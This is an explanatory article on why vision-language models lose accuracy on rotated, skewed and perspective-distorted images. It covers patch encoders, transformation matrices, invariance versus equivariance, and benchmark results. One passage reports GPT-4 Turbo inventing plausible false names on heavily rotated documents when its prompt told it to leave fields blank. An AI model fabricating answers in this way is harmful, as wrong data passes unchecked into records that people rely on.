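# Why vision-language models fail on rotated and skewed images, and whether robustness can be built in

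## What do rotation and skew do to an image, and how should a model's answer respond?

A vision-language model takes an image and a piece of text, usually a question or an instruction, and answers in text. People use these models to extract figures from invoices, describe photographs and answer questions about charts. Accuracy often falls when the image isn't upright, for example because a page was scanned sideways or a phone was tilted. Biswas and Talukdar (2024) studied this effect on documents in *Robustness of Structured Data Extraction from In-plane Rotated Documents*. They suggested that developers either turn the page upright before the model reads it or build models whose architecture and training make them robust to rotation. Whether such built-in robustness is possible, and whether it is worth the trouble when one could straighten the page instead, depends first on what rotation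 does to an image and on what counts as the right answer to a rotated one.

### From pixels to an answer

The usual vision-language model consists of a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder is usually a vision transformer, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced for classifying images. It first cuts the image into square patches of P by P pixels, so an image H pixels high and W pixels wide yields N = HW/P² patches. A scanned receipt 480 pixels wide and 800 high, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 30 columns and 50 rows, or 1,500 patches. Each patch of a colour image holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. The encoder puts these in a single list and multiplies it by a learned matrix to produce a vector of fixed length (1,024 numbers in the "Large" version). It then adds a positional encoding, a signal that marks where in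 the image the patch came from.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 24 in the Large version. In each layer, an operation called self-attention mixes some information from all the other vectors into each one, so the vector for a patch showing a "7" can end up containing information about the digits beside it. The last layer outputs a list of patch tokens, one vector for each small square of the image.

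A language model also works on vectors, one for each word or fragment of a word, but its vectors have a different length and a different meaning from the encoder's. The projector, a small network, translates between the two. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, put the whole arrangement into one line, which in slightly simplified notation reads

$$p(a \mid x, q) = f\big(a \mid [P(E(x));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)]\big)$$

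Here x is the image, q the question and a the answer; E is the encoder, P the projector and f the language model. The term emb(q) is the list of vectors for the words of the question, and the semicolon joins the two lists end to end. The language model processes the projected patches exactly as it does words. It writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the image tokens, the question and the text written so far. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes this process for models of this type in general. The parts can differ greatly in size. Lee and colleagues joined an encoder of about 400 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to a language model of 743 billion, through a projector of 50 million.

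Models differ in how they pass patch vectors to the language model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a widely used open family of models whose projector compresses each 2 × 2 block of patch vectors into a single token, which would reduce the receipt's 1,500 vectors to 375. Qwen3-VL also takes vectors from three levels of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes a simpler design in Qwen3-VL's predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL, which places the patch vectors in the language model's context like any other token. In all these designs the language model receives no pixels, so if the encoder and projector drop a fact about the image, such as which way up it was, the language model can only guess at it.

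Training sets a model's parameters in two phases. Pre-training is a long run on a large, general body of data, and fine-tuning then trains the resulting model further on a smaller body of data chosen for a purpose. Vision-language models are a little more complicated, because the encoder and the language model have usually been pre-trained separately before developers train them to work together. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025), which describes an open model, first trains the projector alone on 558,000 examples, then all three parts on 85 million pairs of images and text, and finally all three on 22 million examples of instructions with good responses. The last step is fine-tuning. The middle one counts as pre-training, although the dataset's name contains the word "mid-training", and the line between the phases is a matter of convention. The Qwen Team's figures are far larger, at 67 billion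 tokens for the projector alone and then about 2.1 trillion with every part trainable, before a later phase that starts with fine-tuning. *VIVAS* (2026) follows the same order and ends with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a score for each answer steers the training.

A developer who wants a model to cope with rotated pages can put rotated images into pre-training, but a hospital or an accounting firm that downloads the finished model can afford, at most, to fine-tune it. Training can also freeze parts of the model, leaving their parameters unchanged. Lee and colleagues froze both the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector between them. A frozen encoder produces the same patch tokens for a rotated page after training as before, however many rotated pages the training contains.

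### Rotation, shear and perspective

In-plane rotation turns an image about an axis perpendicular to it, as one turns a sheet of paper lying on a desk. A single number describes it, the angle θ. To write it as a matrix, take a point x pixels to the right and y pixels down from the centre of the image, and append a 1, which allows every transformation below to have the same 3 × 3 form:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x' \\ y' \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta & 0 \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

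Because y points down in an image, a positive θ turns the picture clockwise. Nakada and Tanaka (2025), in *Robustness of Structured Data Extraction from Perspectively Distorted Documents*, use the same convention, and one of their examples, a restaurant receipt with a total of 77.83, will do for a calculation. Suppose that the receipt fills the image of 480 by 800 pixels and that the total stands 340 pixels from the left edge and 700 from the top. The centre is at (240, 400), so the total lies 100 pixels to the right of the centre and 300 below it. At θ = 90° the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, which gives

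$$x' = 0 \cdot 100 - 1 \cdot 300 = -300, \qquad y' = 1 \cdot 100 + 0 \cdot 300 = 100$$

The total is now 300 pixels to the left of the centre and 100 below it. The turned image is 800 pixels wide and 480 high, so its centre is at (400, 240) and the total is at (100, 340). The total has moved from near the lower right corner towards the lower left, and its line of print now runs down the image instead of across.

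Researchers who work on documents call this rotation "skew". Biswas and Talukdar use the word as another name for in-plane rotation, and so do Nakada and Tanaka. In other parts of computer vision it has a different meaning: *Homographies*, a chapter of a textbook from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lists skewing next to rotation as a separate transformation. Skew has the document researchers' meaning from here on, and the slanting of a rectangle into a parallelogram goes by its other name, shear. A horizontal shear also has one parameter, k:

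$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & k & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A horizontal skew with k = 0.2 moves a point 300 pixels below the centre 60 pixels to the right, while a point level with the centre doesn't move. Lines of print stay horizontal, but the letters lean. Rotation instead tilts the lines of print and preserves right angles.

Perspective distortion arises when the camera is not parallel to the page. The far edge then comes out shorter than the near one. It is common in photographs of documents, partly because people tilt the phone to keep its shadow off the paper. When Nakada and Tanaka sorted 200 photographs of receipts by eye, they found that 60.5% showed the paper as a symmetrical trapezoid and only 35.5% as a rectangle. The general transformation of this kind is a homography, which allows all nine entries of the matrix to vary and then divides by the third coordinate. With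 w for that coordinate, and m₁₂ for the matrix entry in row 1 and column 2 (and so on for the others), the point (x, y) goes to

$$x' = \frac{m_{11}x + m_{12}y + m_{13}}{w}, \qquad y' = \frac{m_{21}x + m_{22}y + m_{23}}{w}, \qquad \text{where } w = m_{31}x + m_{32}y + m_{33}$$

For rotation and shear, the bottom row of the matrix is (0, 0, 1), so the denominator w is 1 and the division changes nothing. If the bottom row is (0, 0.001, 1) and the rest matches the identity matrix, the denominator at (100, 250) is 1.25 and the point moves to (80, 200). Its mirror image (−100, 250) moves to (−80, 200), while (100, 0) and (−100, 0) stay where they are. A strip with parallel sides 200 pixels apart therefore narrows to 160 pixels at its lower end. Straight lines stay straight under a homography, but parallel lines may not stay parallel, according to the University of Washington's course slides on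 *geometric transformations*.

Only eight of the nine entries are free, because multiplying all nine by the same number scales the top and bottom of each fraction equally and cancels out. Fisher points out in *Summary of Plane Projective Transformations* that a homography can send a square to any four-sided figure, provided that no three corners lie on one line. Four corners with two coordinates each also give eight numbers.

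Eight parameters are too many to test in every combination, because ten values for each would make a hundred million versions of every page. Nakada and Tanaka therefore vary only two, the rotation angle θ and the ratio r of the page's lower edge to its upper edge. They keep the page's height and area fixed, so a page 480 pixels wide with r = 3 becomes a trapezoid 240 pixels wide at the top and 720 at the bottom. When r = 1, the page stays rectangular and their matrix reduces to the rotation matrix above.

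### Invariance and equivariance

Write x for an image, g for a transformation such as a quarter turn, gx for the transformed image, and f for anything that produces an output from an image. That could be a whole model with the question held fixed, or the encoder alone. The function f is invariant to g if the output stays the same:

$$f(gx) = f(x)$$

It is equivariant if the output changes in a known way that corresponds to the transformation:

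$$f(gx) = \rho(g)\,f(x)$$

Here, ρ(g) is the change that g makes to the output. These changes must combine in the same way as the transformations, so two quarter turns in a row have the same effect on the output as one half turn. Invariance is the special case in which ρ(g) leaves the output unchanged.

A program that returns the position of the total on the receipt ought to be equivariant. When the page is rotated a quarter turn, the position measured from the centre should go from (100, 300) to (−300, 100), so ρ(g) is the rotation matrix. For a program that returns the angle of the page, ρ(g) adds 90°. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that convolutional networks, the dominant image models before transformers, have equivariance to shifts built into every layer, so moving the image sideways moves the layer's output sideways too. Their vision transformer has much less of this structure and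 has to learn spatial relations from data.

Neither property guarantees a correct answer. For example, a program that answers "0.00" to every receipt is perfectly invariant. To be usefully robust to rotation, a model must answer correctly whether the page is upright or rotated. Two answers can count as the same even if their strings differ. Nakada and Tanaka count 71.4 and 71.40 as equal, which is sensible for a sum of money.

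### Two kinds of question about one photograph

Suppose we photograph the receipt on a café table, with a cup in the middle of the picture, the receipt to its left and a spoon below it. We then turn the photograph 90° clockwise.

| Question | Answer, upright | Answer, turned 90° clockwise | Behaviour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the total on the receipt? | 77.83 | 77.83 | Invariance |
| Which way up is the photograph? | Upright | Turned 90° clockwise | Equivariance |
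| What is left of the cup? | The receipt | The spoon | Equivariance |

The table's answers to the cup question assume that "left" means left in the picture as shown. Someone asking how the objects were actually laid out would want "the receipt" both times, so a test of rotated images has to specify which meaning it intends. When "left" refers to the picture, no rule can turn the single answer "the receipt" into "the spoon", because the first answer contains no information about spoons. But the full list of what lies to the left of the cup, above it, to the right and below changes predictably. A clockwise quarter turn moves the object below the cup to its left, the object on its left to above it, and so on. The model needs an internal equivariant description of the scene, from which it can read off the answer.

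An encoder that was exactly invariant to rotation would make this impossible. If E(gx) = E(x), the language model receives identical tokens for the upright and rotated photographs, so it has no basis for answering differently. It would report the total correctly at every angle but get the other two questions wrong at some angles. The invariance needed for the receipt therefore belongs at the end of the process, in the answer to a particular question. Anis, Ali and Sarfraz (2025) similarly argue in *On the Limitations of Vision-Language Models in Understanding Image Transforms* that models should be invariant when a task needs it and aware of the transformation when a task needs that. They discuss CLIP and SigLIP, two models that match images with captions; a successor of SigLIP serves as the vision encoder in Qwen3-VL. They worry that invariance may prevent such models from recognizing that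 an image has been transformed. Exact invariance must have this effect, but an encoder that is only roughly invariant might still leave traces of the angle that a language model could use.

A model also needs some sense of orientation to read the total, even though its answer must not depend on orientation. In most typefaces a 6 turned upside down is a 9. The word "Total" and the number 77.83 belong together because they are on the same line, but after a quarter turn that line runs vertically, and anyone reading from left to right will pair the word with something else. Nakada and Tanaka score character recognition separately from structure recognition, by which they mean reading order. A model can do both by working out which way the print runs and reading in that direction. If another program straightens the image first and does not pass on the angle it removed, the model will read the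 total correctly but report that the photograph was upright.

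## How much accuracy do models lose on rotated and skewed images?

In published tests, models lose anywhere from almost none to nearly all of their accuracy on rotated and skewed images, depending on the angle, the task and the model. Researchers test documents by rotating or tilting a page and checking whether the model still extracts the right text. For photographs, they ask the model about the content of a rotated picture or which way up it is.

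### Names and receipts

Biswas and Talukdar based their two proposals on a small experiment. They generated a sample document, rotated it through a full circle in steps of 5°, and at each step asked three models for a person's first and last name. The prompt included a template with a slot for each. They measured the Levenshtein distance between each answer and the true name, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. An exact answer has a distance of 0, and "June" for "Jane" has a distance of 1. They used these distances to identify a safe rotation range for each model, within which it stayed close to its accuracy on the upright document.

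| Model | Counter-clockwise limit | Clockwise limit | Behaviour beyond the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 30° | about 35° | Wrong names at almost every angle |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | about 25° | about 25° | Mostly no values |
| LLaVA 1.6 | about 25° | about 10° | Mostly no values |

GPT-4 Turbo tolerated a total of about 65° of rotation across both directions, Claude 3 Sonnet 50° and LLaVA 1.6 only 35°, and LLaVA made errors even within its range. The paper's results section ranks the models in this order, but its conclusion puts LLaVA ahead of Claude, which contradicts the measurements. A smaller error is that the paper places one of Claude's worst angles near 335°, which is the edge of its safe range.

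How the models behaved outside their ranges may matter more than the ranges themselves. Claude and LLaVA returned nothing, as the prompt instructed, but GPT-4 Turbo supplied false names at angles from 40° to 325° despite having the same instructions. A clerk can see that a blank field needs checking, but a plausible wrong name goes into the database. Levenshtein distance does not capture this difference. Biswas and Talukdar replaced each missing value with a placeholder string and measured the distance from that, so Claude's steady distance of 6 at large angles depends on the placeholder's spelling. An invented name that resembled the true one would have scored better than a blank.

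Two names from a synthetic page are too little data to locate a threshold to within 5°, and LLaVA's asymmetric range may be due to the particular page used. Biswas and Talukdar also report that the ranges shrank on old or stained documents, but they give no data. The experiment is most useful as a record of early 2024, when models that could read an upright page could fail completely on the same page at 45°.

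Nakada and Tanaka used more pages and a more realistic task. They took ten nearly undistorted receipts from a public collection and transformed each with every combination of 19 rotation angles, from −90° to 90° in steps of 10°, and nine ratios of the lower edge to the upper edge, from 1/4 to 4. This gave 171 versions of each receipt and 1,710 images in all. Gemini 1.5 Pro had to extract the vendor, date, items with their quantities and prices, subtotal, tax, total, payment and change. Nakada and Tanaka scored each sum of money 1 if it was numerically right and 0 otherwise. They scored the vendor and date by string similarity, with 1 for an exact match.

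Scores were high at 0° and ±90° and lower in between. The paper presents them as shaded grids with few numbers, so the average loss is hard to state, but accuracy varied across the eight entries. Nearly all the vendor scores stayed above 0.98, and Gemini read the digits of the date almost perfectly, so it could evidently recognise tilted characters. The errors were in the subtotal, tax, total and item list, where the model had to match a label with a number some distance away on the same line.

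Matching a label to its figure is harder on a tilted page. Suppose the word "Total" and the figure 77.83 stand 300 pixels apart on a receipt with lines 25 pixels apart. If the receipt turns 20° clockwise, the figure ends up 300 × sin 20° ≈ 103 pixels lower than its label, while the labels at the left edge are now 25 × cos 20° ≈ 23.5 pixels apart vertically. The figure is therefore level with a point between the fourth and fifth labels below its own, and a reader who moves straight across the image will pair it with the wrong one. Nakada and Tanaka saw this kind of damage when they asked Gemini to transcribe the whole receipt. An item, its quantity and its price, which share a row on the upright receipt, often came out on several different rows.

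After a quarter turn, the entries of a row line up again as a column. Nakada and Tanaka think this helps explain the recovery at ±90°, and they add that the training data of such models probably include many pages scanned sideways. Both explanations are plausible, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. The recovery also doesn't fit easily with the earlier results, in which Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo failed at both 45° and 90°. The two studies used different models, pages and prompts, any of which could explain the discrepancy.

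Some details of the receipt results have no explanation yet. Counter-clockwise rotation lowered scores for sums of money severely and clockwise rotation only mildly, while scores for the item list were lowest near −20° and 70°. Perspective distortion made little difference at 0° and ±90° but increased the losses at angles in between, particularly when the lower edge was longer. The score for change given fell less than the others because few receipts showed any, so an empty answer was often correct at every angle. Nakada and Tanaka infer that correcting the rotation alone would restore most of the accuracy, but they did not test this.

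### Tilted pages in 2026

Both of these experiments rotated images by computer. In *Real5-OmniDocBench*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead printed all 1,355 pages of an existing benchmark and captured each one under five physical conditions: scanning, warped paper, photography of a screen, uneven lighting, and skew. For the skew condition, they photographed the pages with phones held in five kinds of pose. One pose produces in-plane rotation, two produce foreshortening or a trapezoid, one combines several tilts, and one is an extreme tilt with severe distortion at the edges. The skew subset therefore covers more than what the document literature usually calls skew. They also corrected any page that had accidentally come out sideways or upside down, so the subset tests tilted cameras but not pages in the wrong orientation.

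The task is document parsing, in which a model converts a whole page, with its tables and formulas, into structured text. The overall score is

$$\text{Overall} = \frac{100\,(1-d) + T + F}{3}$$

where d is the Levenshtein distance between the model's text and the true text, divided by the length of the longer one; T is the similarity of the tables and F that of the formulas, each out of 100. On the skew subset, the largest Qwen3-VL model had d = 0.077, T = 83.41 and F = 83.96, which gives 86.56. Errors in reading order have a separate score that doesn't enter this average.

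The SeerRay Team's *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (September 2026) adds several newer systems to the comparison. Because Cui and colleagues give no scores for the original digital pages, the scanned copies are the closest to an undistorted baseline. Some of the scans are slightly slanted, so the differences below may understate the loss a little.

| System | Type | Scanned | Skew subset | Difference |
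|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | General | 90.08 | 89.61 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 89.47 | 89.45 | −0.02 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | General | 88.85 | 88.79 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | General | 89.43 | 86.56 | −2.87 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 84.43 | 75.00 | −9.43 |
| Xiaomi-OCR-0 | Document specialist | 96.41 | 94.46 | −1.95 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | Document specialist | 94.74 | 92.66 | −2.08 |
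| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | Document specialist | 93.43 | 91.66 | −1.77 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | Document specialist | 92.11 | 77.47 | −14.64 |
| GLM-OCR | Document specialist | 92.67 | 85.39 | −7.28 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Document specialist | 92.11 | 81.26 | −10.85 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | Document specialist | 89.59 | 61.28 | −28.31 |
| PP-StructureV3 | Older pipeline of separate tools | 84.68 | 37.98 | −46.70 |

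Three of the five general models lost less than half a point. The specialists lost anywhere from about 2 points to 28, although several of them scored nearly the same on scanned pages. A good score on flat, upright documents is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy on pages photographed at an angle.

The component scores resemble the receipt results. On skewed pages, GLM-OCR's text error rose from 0.054 to 0.099, but its reading-order error rose more, from 0.061 to 0.156, and its table score fell by 12 points. Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing on any component, and its table score was slightly higher than on the scans. The older PP-StructureV3 did badly on every component, with a text error of 0.557 and a table score of 25.

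Specialised systems may lose some of their accuracy before a vision-language model reads any text. In many of them, a layout detector first finds the blocks of text, tables and formulas, and a model then reads each block from a cropped image. If the detector can only draw upright rectangles, its crops fit a tilted page poorly. A paragraph 1,000 pixels wide and 200 high, turned by 10°, needs an upright rectangle 1,000 × sin 10° + 200 × cos 10° ≈ 371 pixels high. That crop is nearly twice as tall as the paragraph and is likely to include parts of neighbouring blocks. *RT-DocLayout* (2026), which describes a detector that models the geometry of the blocks more precisely, reports that box-based detectors lose more accuracy on warped and skewed pages. The PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 recogniser reached the 91.66 in the table when used with this detector.

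So these scores measure whole systems, including the leading entry, Xiaomi-OCR-0, which relies on a separate detector to cut up the page. Its stated size of 0.8 billion parameters excludes that detector. The scores also call for some caution because of who produced them. *PaddleOCR-VL-1.5* (2026), Baidu's report on one of its own document models, introduced the benchmark, and Baidu's later model leads the table in the benchmark paper. The SeerRay Team also measured its own system. The scores may still be correct, but no independent group here has an incentive to check them.

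In Cui and colleagues' table, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 beats every general model on the skew subset with only 0.9 billion parameters. But DeepSeek-OCR 2, GLM-OCR and MinerU2.5-Pro all score below Gemini 3 Pro there, although all three beat it on scans. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's broad conclusion that small specialised models consistently outperform much larger general ones under physical distortion. From PaddleOCR-VL to version 1.5, the score on skewed pages rose by 14 points while the recogniser stayed at 0.9 billion parameters, so a small system can overcome most of this weakness.

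Leading models clearly cope well with the tilts that occur when people photograph a page with some care, but these results may not overturn those of 2024 for larger rotations. Cui and colleagues do not report the angles, and they removed quarter and half turns, which leaves the range from 45° to 180° largely untested. Their quality checks may also have made the test slightly easier. They used a group of models to flag pages on which every model scored close to zero, inspected these by hand and photographed the unusable ones again. This rightly removed blurred pictures, but it focused the inspection on the pages that defeated all the models.

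Losses are larger when several kinds of damage occur together. *Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training* (2026) introduces Wild-OmniDocBench, a set of photographs of pages that were either printed and then folded, bent or crumpled, or displayed on screens. The printed pages were photographed in varied light. The *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* gives PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 a score of 87.36 on this set and 96.33 on clean pages from version 1.6 of OmniDocBench, and gives Xiaomi's own system 87.94 and 96.83. Those gaps of about nine points are more than four times the same systems' losses on the skew subset, but the scores don't separate the effect of geometry from the effects of creases, glare and blur.

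### Which way up is the photograph?

For photographs, the simplest test is to ask the model how far the picture has been rotated. For *RotBench* (2025), Niu, Cho and colleagues assembled 300 pictures of people, everyday scenes and landscapes, plus a harder set of 50 that partly overlaps with them. They cropped the pictures to squares so that the frame's shape would not reveal the rotation, and discarded those that look much the same at every angle, such as a table seen from directly above. Each picture appears at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and the model chooses among these four angles, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25. Angles are measured counter-clockwise, so 270° is a quarter turn clockwise.

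Three people answered the same questions for the harder set and scored between 0.97 and 0.99 at every angle. These scores are slightly inflated because the same three people had helped choose the pictures, and the researchers dropped any picture that two of them got wrong, though they dropped only two. Without extra help, the models scored as follows on the 50 harder pictures.

| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
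|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| o3 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Molmo-7B-O | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The perfect scores at 0° are meaningful only alongside the other three columns. Molmo got all the upright pictures right because it answered "0°" to every picture, whatever its rotation. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also gave that answer for nearly all the upside-down pictures.

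Most of the stronger models' errors involved quarter turns. A model that recognised every sideways picture as sideways, but could not tell which way it had been turned, would average 0.5 over the 90° and 270° columns. GPT-5 averaged exactly 0.5, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came close. To test direction alone, Niu and colleagues gave GPT-4o only sideways pictures from the larger set and told it there were two possibilities. It called most of them counter-clockwise, correctly identifying 248 of the 300 counter-clockwise turns but only 41 of the 300 clockwise ones.

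Niu and colleagues suggest that this could be a perceptual bias towards one direction, but another of their experiments points to a tendency to answer 90 whichever direction that number stands for. They repeated the four-way test with the angles counted clockwise, which swapped the correct answers for the two sideways positions. GPT-4o now scored 0.66 on pictures turned a quarter clockwise, which it had mostly got wrong before, and 0.20 on those turned a quarter counter-clockwise, which it had mostly got right. A model that detects that a picture is on its side and then gives the more common answer would behave like this.

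GPT-5's average of 0.5 on the four-way test is close to a coin toss only by coincidence, because confusing clockwise with counter-clockwise turns can't fully explain it. On the two-way test with the 50 harder pictures, GPT-5 got 41 of the counter-clockwise turns and 37 of the clockwise ones right, or 78% overall. Niu and colleagues conclude that on the four-way test it also mistook sideways pictures for upright or upside-down ones.

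Most attempts to help the models shifted errors between 90° and 270° rotations. When Niu and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.88 at 90° but fell from 0.19 to 0.03 at 270°. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.53 at 90° and hardly changed at 270°. In one published example, GPT-4o's reasoning treated 90° counter-clockwise and 270° clockwise as different, although they are the same rotation. Showing Qwen2.5-VL-7B up to 40 solved examples did not consistently improve its accuracy.

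Niu and colleagues also supplied captions, the positions of the main objects, depth maps, object outlines, and scene graphs, which are lists of relations such as "lamp above table". They produced these separately for each rotated picture. With everything included, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.19 to 0.36 at 270° on the larger set and fell from 0.69 to 0.46 at 90°. The scene graphs may help explain why the extra material did so little. GPT-4o had written them, and about a third of the relations it listed for an upright picture reappeared unchanged when the picture lay on its side, compared with 16% when it was upside down. A lamp that is above the table in the upright picture should be beside it after a quarter turn. GPT-4o seems to have often described the usual arrangement of such objects instead of the one in the picture, so the scene graphs carried little information about the angle.

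One aid, a grid of rotated copies, worked better for models trained to reason at length. Niu and colleagues showed the model the picture alongside three further rotated copies and asked it to find the most familiar one and work out the picture's rotation from that. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71, 0.73 and 0.74 at the three rotated angles. With a simpler version of the grid, o3 reached 0.81 at 270° but only 0.23 at 90°. The prompt printed in the paper labels two of the three copies as rotated by 270°, so one label must be wrong. If the models received that wording, the grid may help more than these scores suggest. A related method has the model judge four rotated copies separately and takes the majority answer, which in effect determines how to straighten the image.

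Limiting the task to four angles makes it easier than it would be in practice. When Niu and colleagues rotated the pictures by random amounts and asked for the angle in degrees, GPT-4o was off by 61° on average and Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 89°. Blind guessing would be off by 90° on average, since the largest possible error is 180°.

### What does the turned photograph show?

Most users ask a model what is in a photograph, not what its angle is. In *When Relations Break*, Shin, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about how objects relate to each other, such as where one object is relative to another or what a person is doing with an object. They took the questions from three existing collections, turned the pictures 90° clockwise, and compared the models' answers with the correct answers for the upright pictures. The figures are percentages of correct answers, first for the upright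 pictures and then for the turned ones.

| Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reefknot, multiple choice | 88.5 → 82.6 | 86.1 → 80.9 | 80.1 → 73.3 |
| Reefknot, yes or no | 76.6 → 73.0 | 75.4 → 71.7 | 72.3 → 65.2 |
| R-Bench, yes or no | 80.2 → 78.5 | 76.0 → 48.9 | 79.7 → 72.7 |
| MMRel, yes or no | 89.8 → 58.8 | 90.9 → 53.3 | 64.0 → 30.5 |

Every model lost accuracy on every collection, but the loss ranged from less than 2 points to nearly 38. Five open models that Shin and colleagues tested on R-Bench lost between 0 and 6 points, with hardly any difference between clockwise and counter-clockwise turns. The one with no loss, DeepSeek-Janus 7B, scored 64.66% in all three positions. A model that gave the same answer to every question would also show no loss, so this result is weak evidence of robustness.

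The largest losses, on MMRel, are hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 30% on yes-or-no questions, far below the 50% expected from random guessing if both answers were equally common. Confusion alone rarely produces such a low score. One possible cause is that words such as "left" are ambiguous in a rotated image. Shin and colleagues accept only answers that fit the upright scene, reasoning that people mentally turn the scene upright before answering, but the questions don't include this rule. An unknown part of the loss may therefore reflect a different interpretation of the questions.

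Shin and colleagues found that telling GPT-5.1 the picture had been rotated improved its accuracy only minimally. They tested this only on Reefknot, where GPT-5.1 had lost 4 to 6 points, and not on MMRel, where the ambiguity could matter most. Turning the picture back before giving it to the model worked much better, and brought GPT-5.1 to within about half a point of its upright scores on Reefknot. The paper's conclusion calls both remedies partial, which understates how well the second one worked.

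In the same study, Shin and colleagues also applied moderate blur, speckled noise, coarse pixels and oversaturated colour to the MMRel pictures. GPT-5.1 lost 2.5 to 4.3 points, compared with 31 points for the quarter turn. Deblurring software recovered most of the loss from blur. The losses were larger on perceptual multiple-choice questions from Reefknot, at 9 to 12 points.

For R-Bench, the paper reports losses of 9 to 12 points from the same kinds of damage and concludes that cleaning up the picture fails to restore the model's reasoning. These losses appear to come from a calculation error, because they match a baseline of 89.83%, which is GPT-5.1's upright score on MMRel. Its upright score on R-Bench was 80.15%, and it scored between 78.04% and 80.84% with damaged pictures, so the damage lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points and left little for cleanup to restore.

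### Naming the angle and answering the question

A model can fail to identify an image's angle but still answer questions about the image correctly, and the reverse can also happen. Gemini 1.5 Pro extracted data from receipts rotated ±90° almost as well as from upright ones, while the later Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the direction of sideways photographs only 40 to 50% of the time. GPT-5 was only slightly better at identifying the direction, yet GPT-5.1 lost less than 2 points on R-Bench when the images were sideways. Telling GPT-5.1 the angle barely improved its answers on Reefknot, so knowing the angle isn't enough for a correct answer.

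These comparisons involve different images and, in some cases, different versions of a model. The studies of receipts, angles and relations each used only one kind of question, so none of them tested the same model on both kinds with the same image. The document scores include systems from September 2026, but RotBench and the study of relations tested no model released after 2025.

A low RotBench score therefore doesn't prove that a model will misread a sideways invoice. The score matters directly when the task is to identify the angle, such as when a robot has to work out how its camera is tilted or someone wants to use the model to sort scans into upright and sideways pages. For someone who only needs the total on a receipt, the relevant measure is how accurately the model extracts that total.

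*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tested a further skill by asking nine open models, including Qwen3.5-VL-9B, to predict what an image would show after a 180° rotation. Some of the images appear to show a different object or take on a different meaning when upside down. The models rarely predicted the result correctly, and they struggled even when they only had to pick the rotated version from four candidates.

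## Why does a rotated image look so different to the model?

A rotated picture shows the same objects and words as the upright one, but the vision encoder turns it into different vectors. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) measured the change with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They passed images of single characters and rotated copies through four encoders and compared one summary vector per image. Similarity stayed high for rotations up to about 30°, then fell as the angle grew. It fell furthest in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, and less in SigLIP and the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

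This measurement doesn't show the cause. Rotation changes the patches, their positions and the order in which the language model receives them. Training also matters because it determines which of these changes a model has learned to handle.

### Patches

A quarter turn destroys no information if the sides of the image are multiples of the patch size. The receipt's grid changes from 30 columns and 50 rows to 50 columns and 30 rows. Counting from zero, the patch with the total moves from column 21, row 43 to column 6, row 21. But the pixels inside each patch turn too, and the encoder's learned matrix W assigns a separate weight to each pixel position. If p is the list of a patch's pixels and R is the quarter turn's rearrangement of them, the encoder now computes WRp instead of Wp.

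Suppose that, for a greyscale patch of 2 × 2 pixels, one row of W subtracts the lower two pixels from the upper two, and another subtracts the right two from the left two. A patch that is white (1) above and black (0) below gives the outputs 2 and 0. After a clockwise quarter turn, the white half is on the right and the outputs are 0 and −2. The outputs would stay the same for every patch only if WR = W, where R is the matrix that rotates the patch. Each row of W would then have to give equal weight to all pixels that quarter turns move onto one another. Such a matrix would give the same outputs for a horizontal stroke through the middle of the patch as for a vertical one, so it would be a poor first step for reading text.

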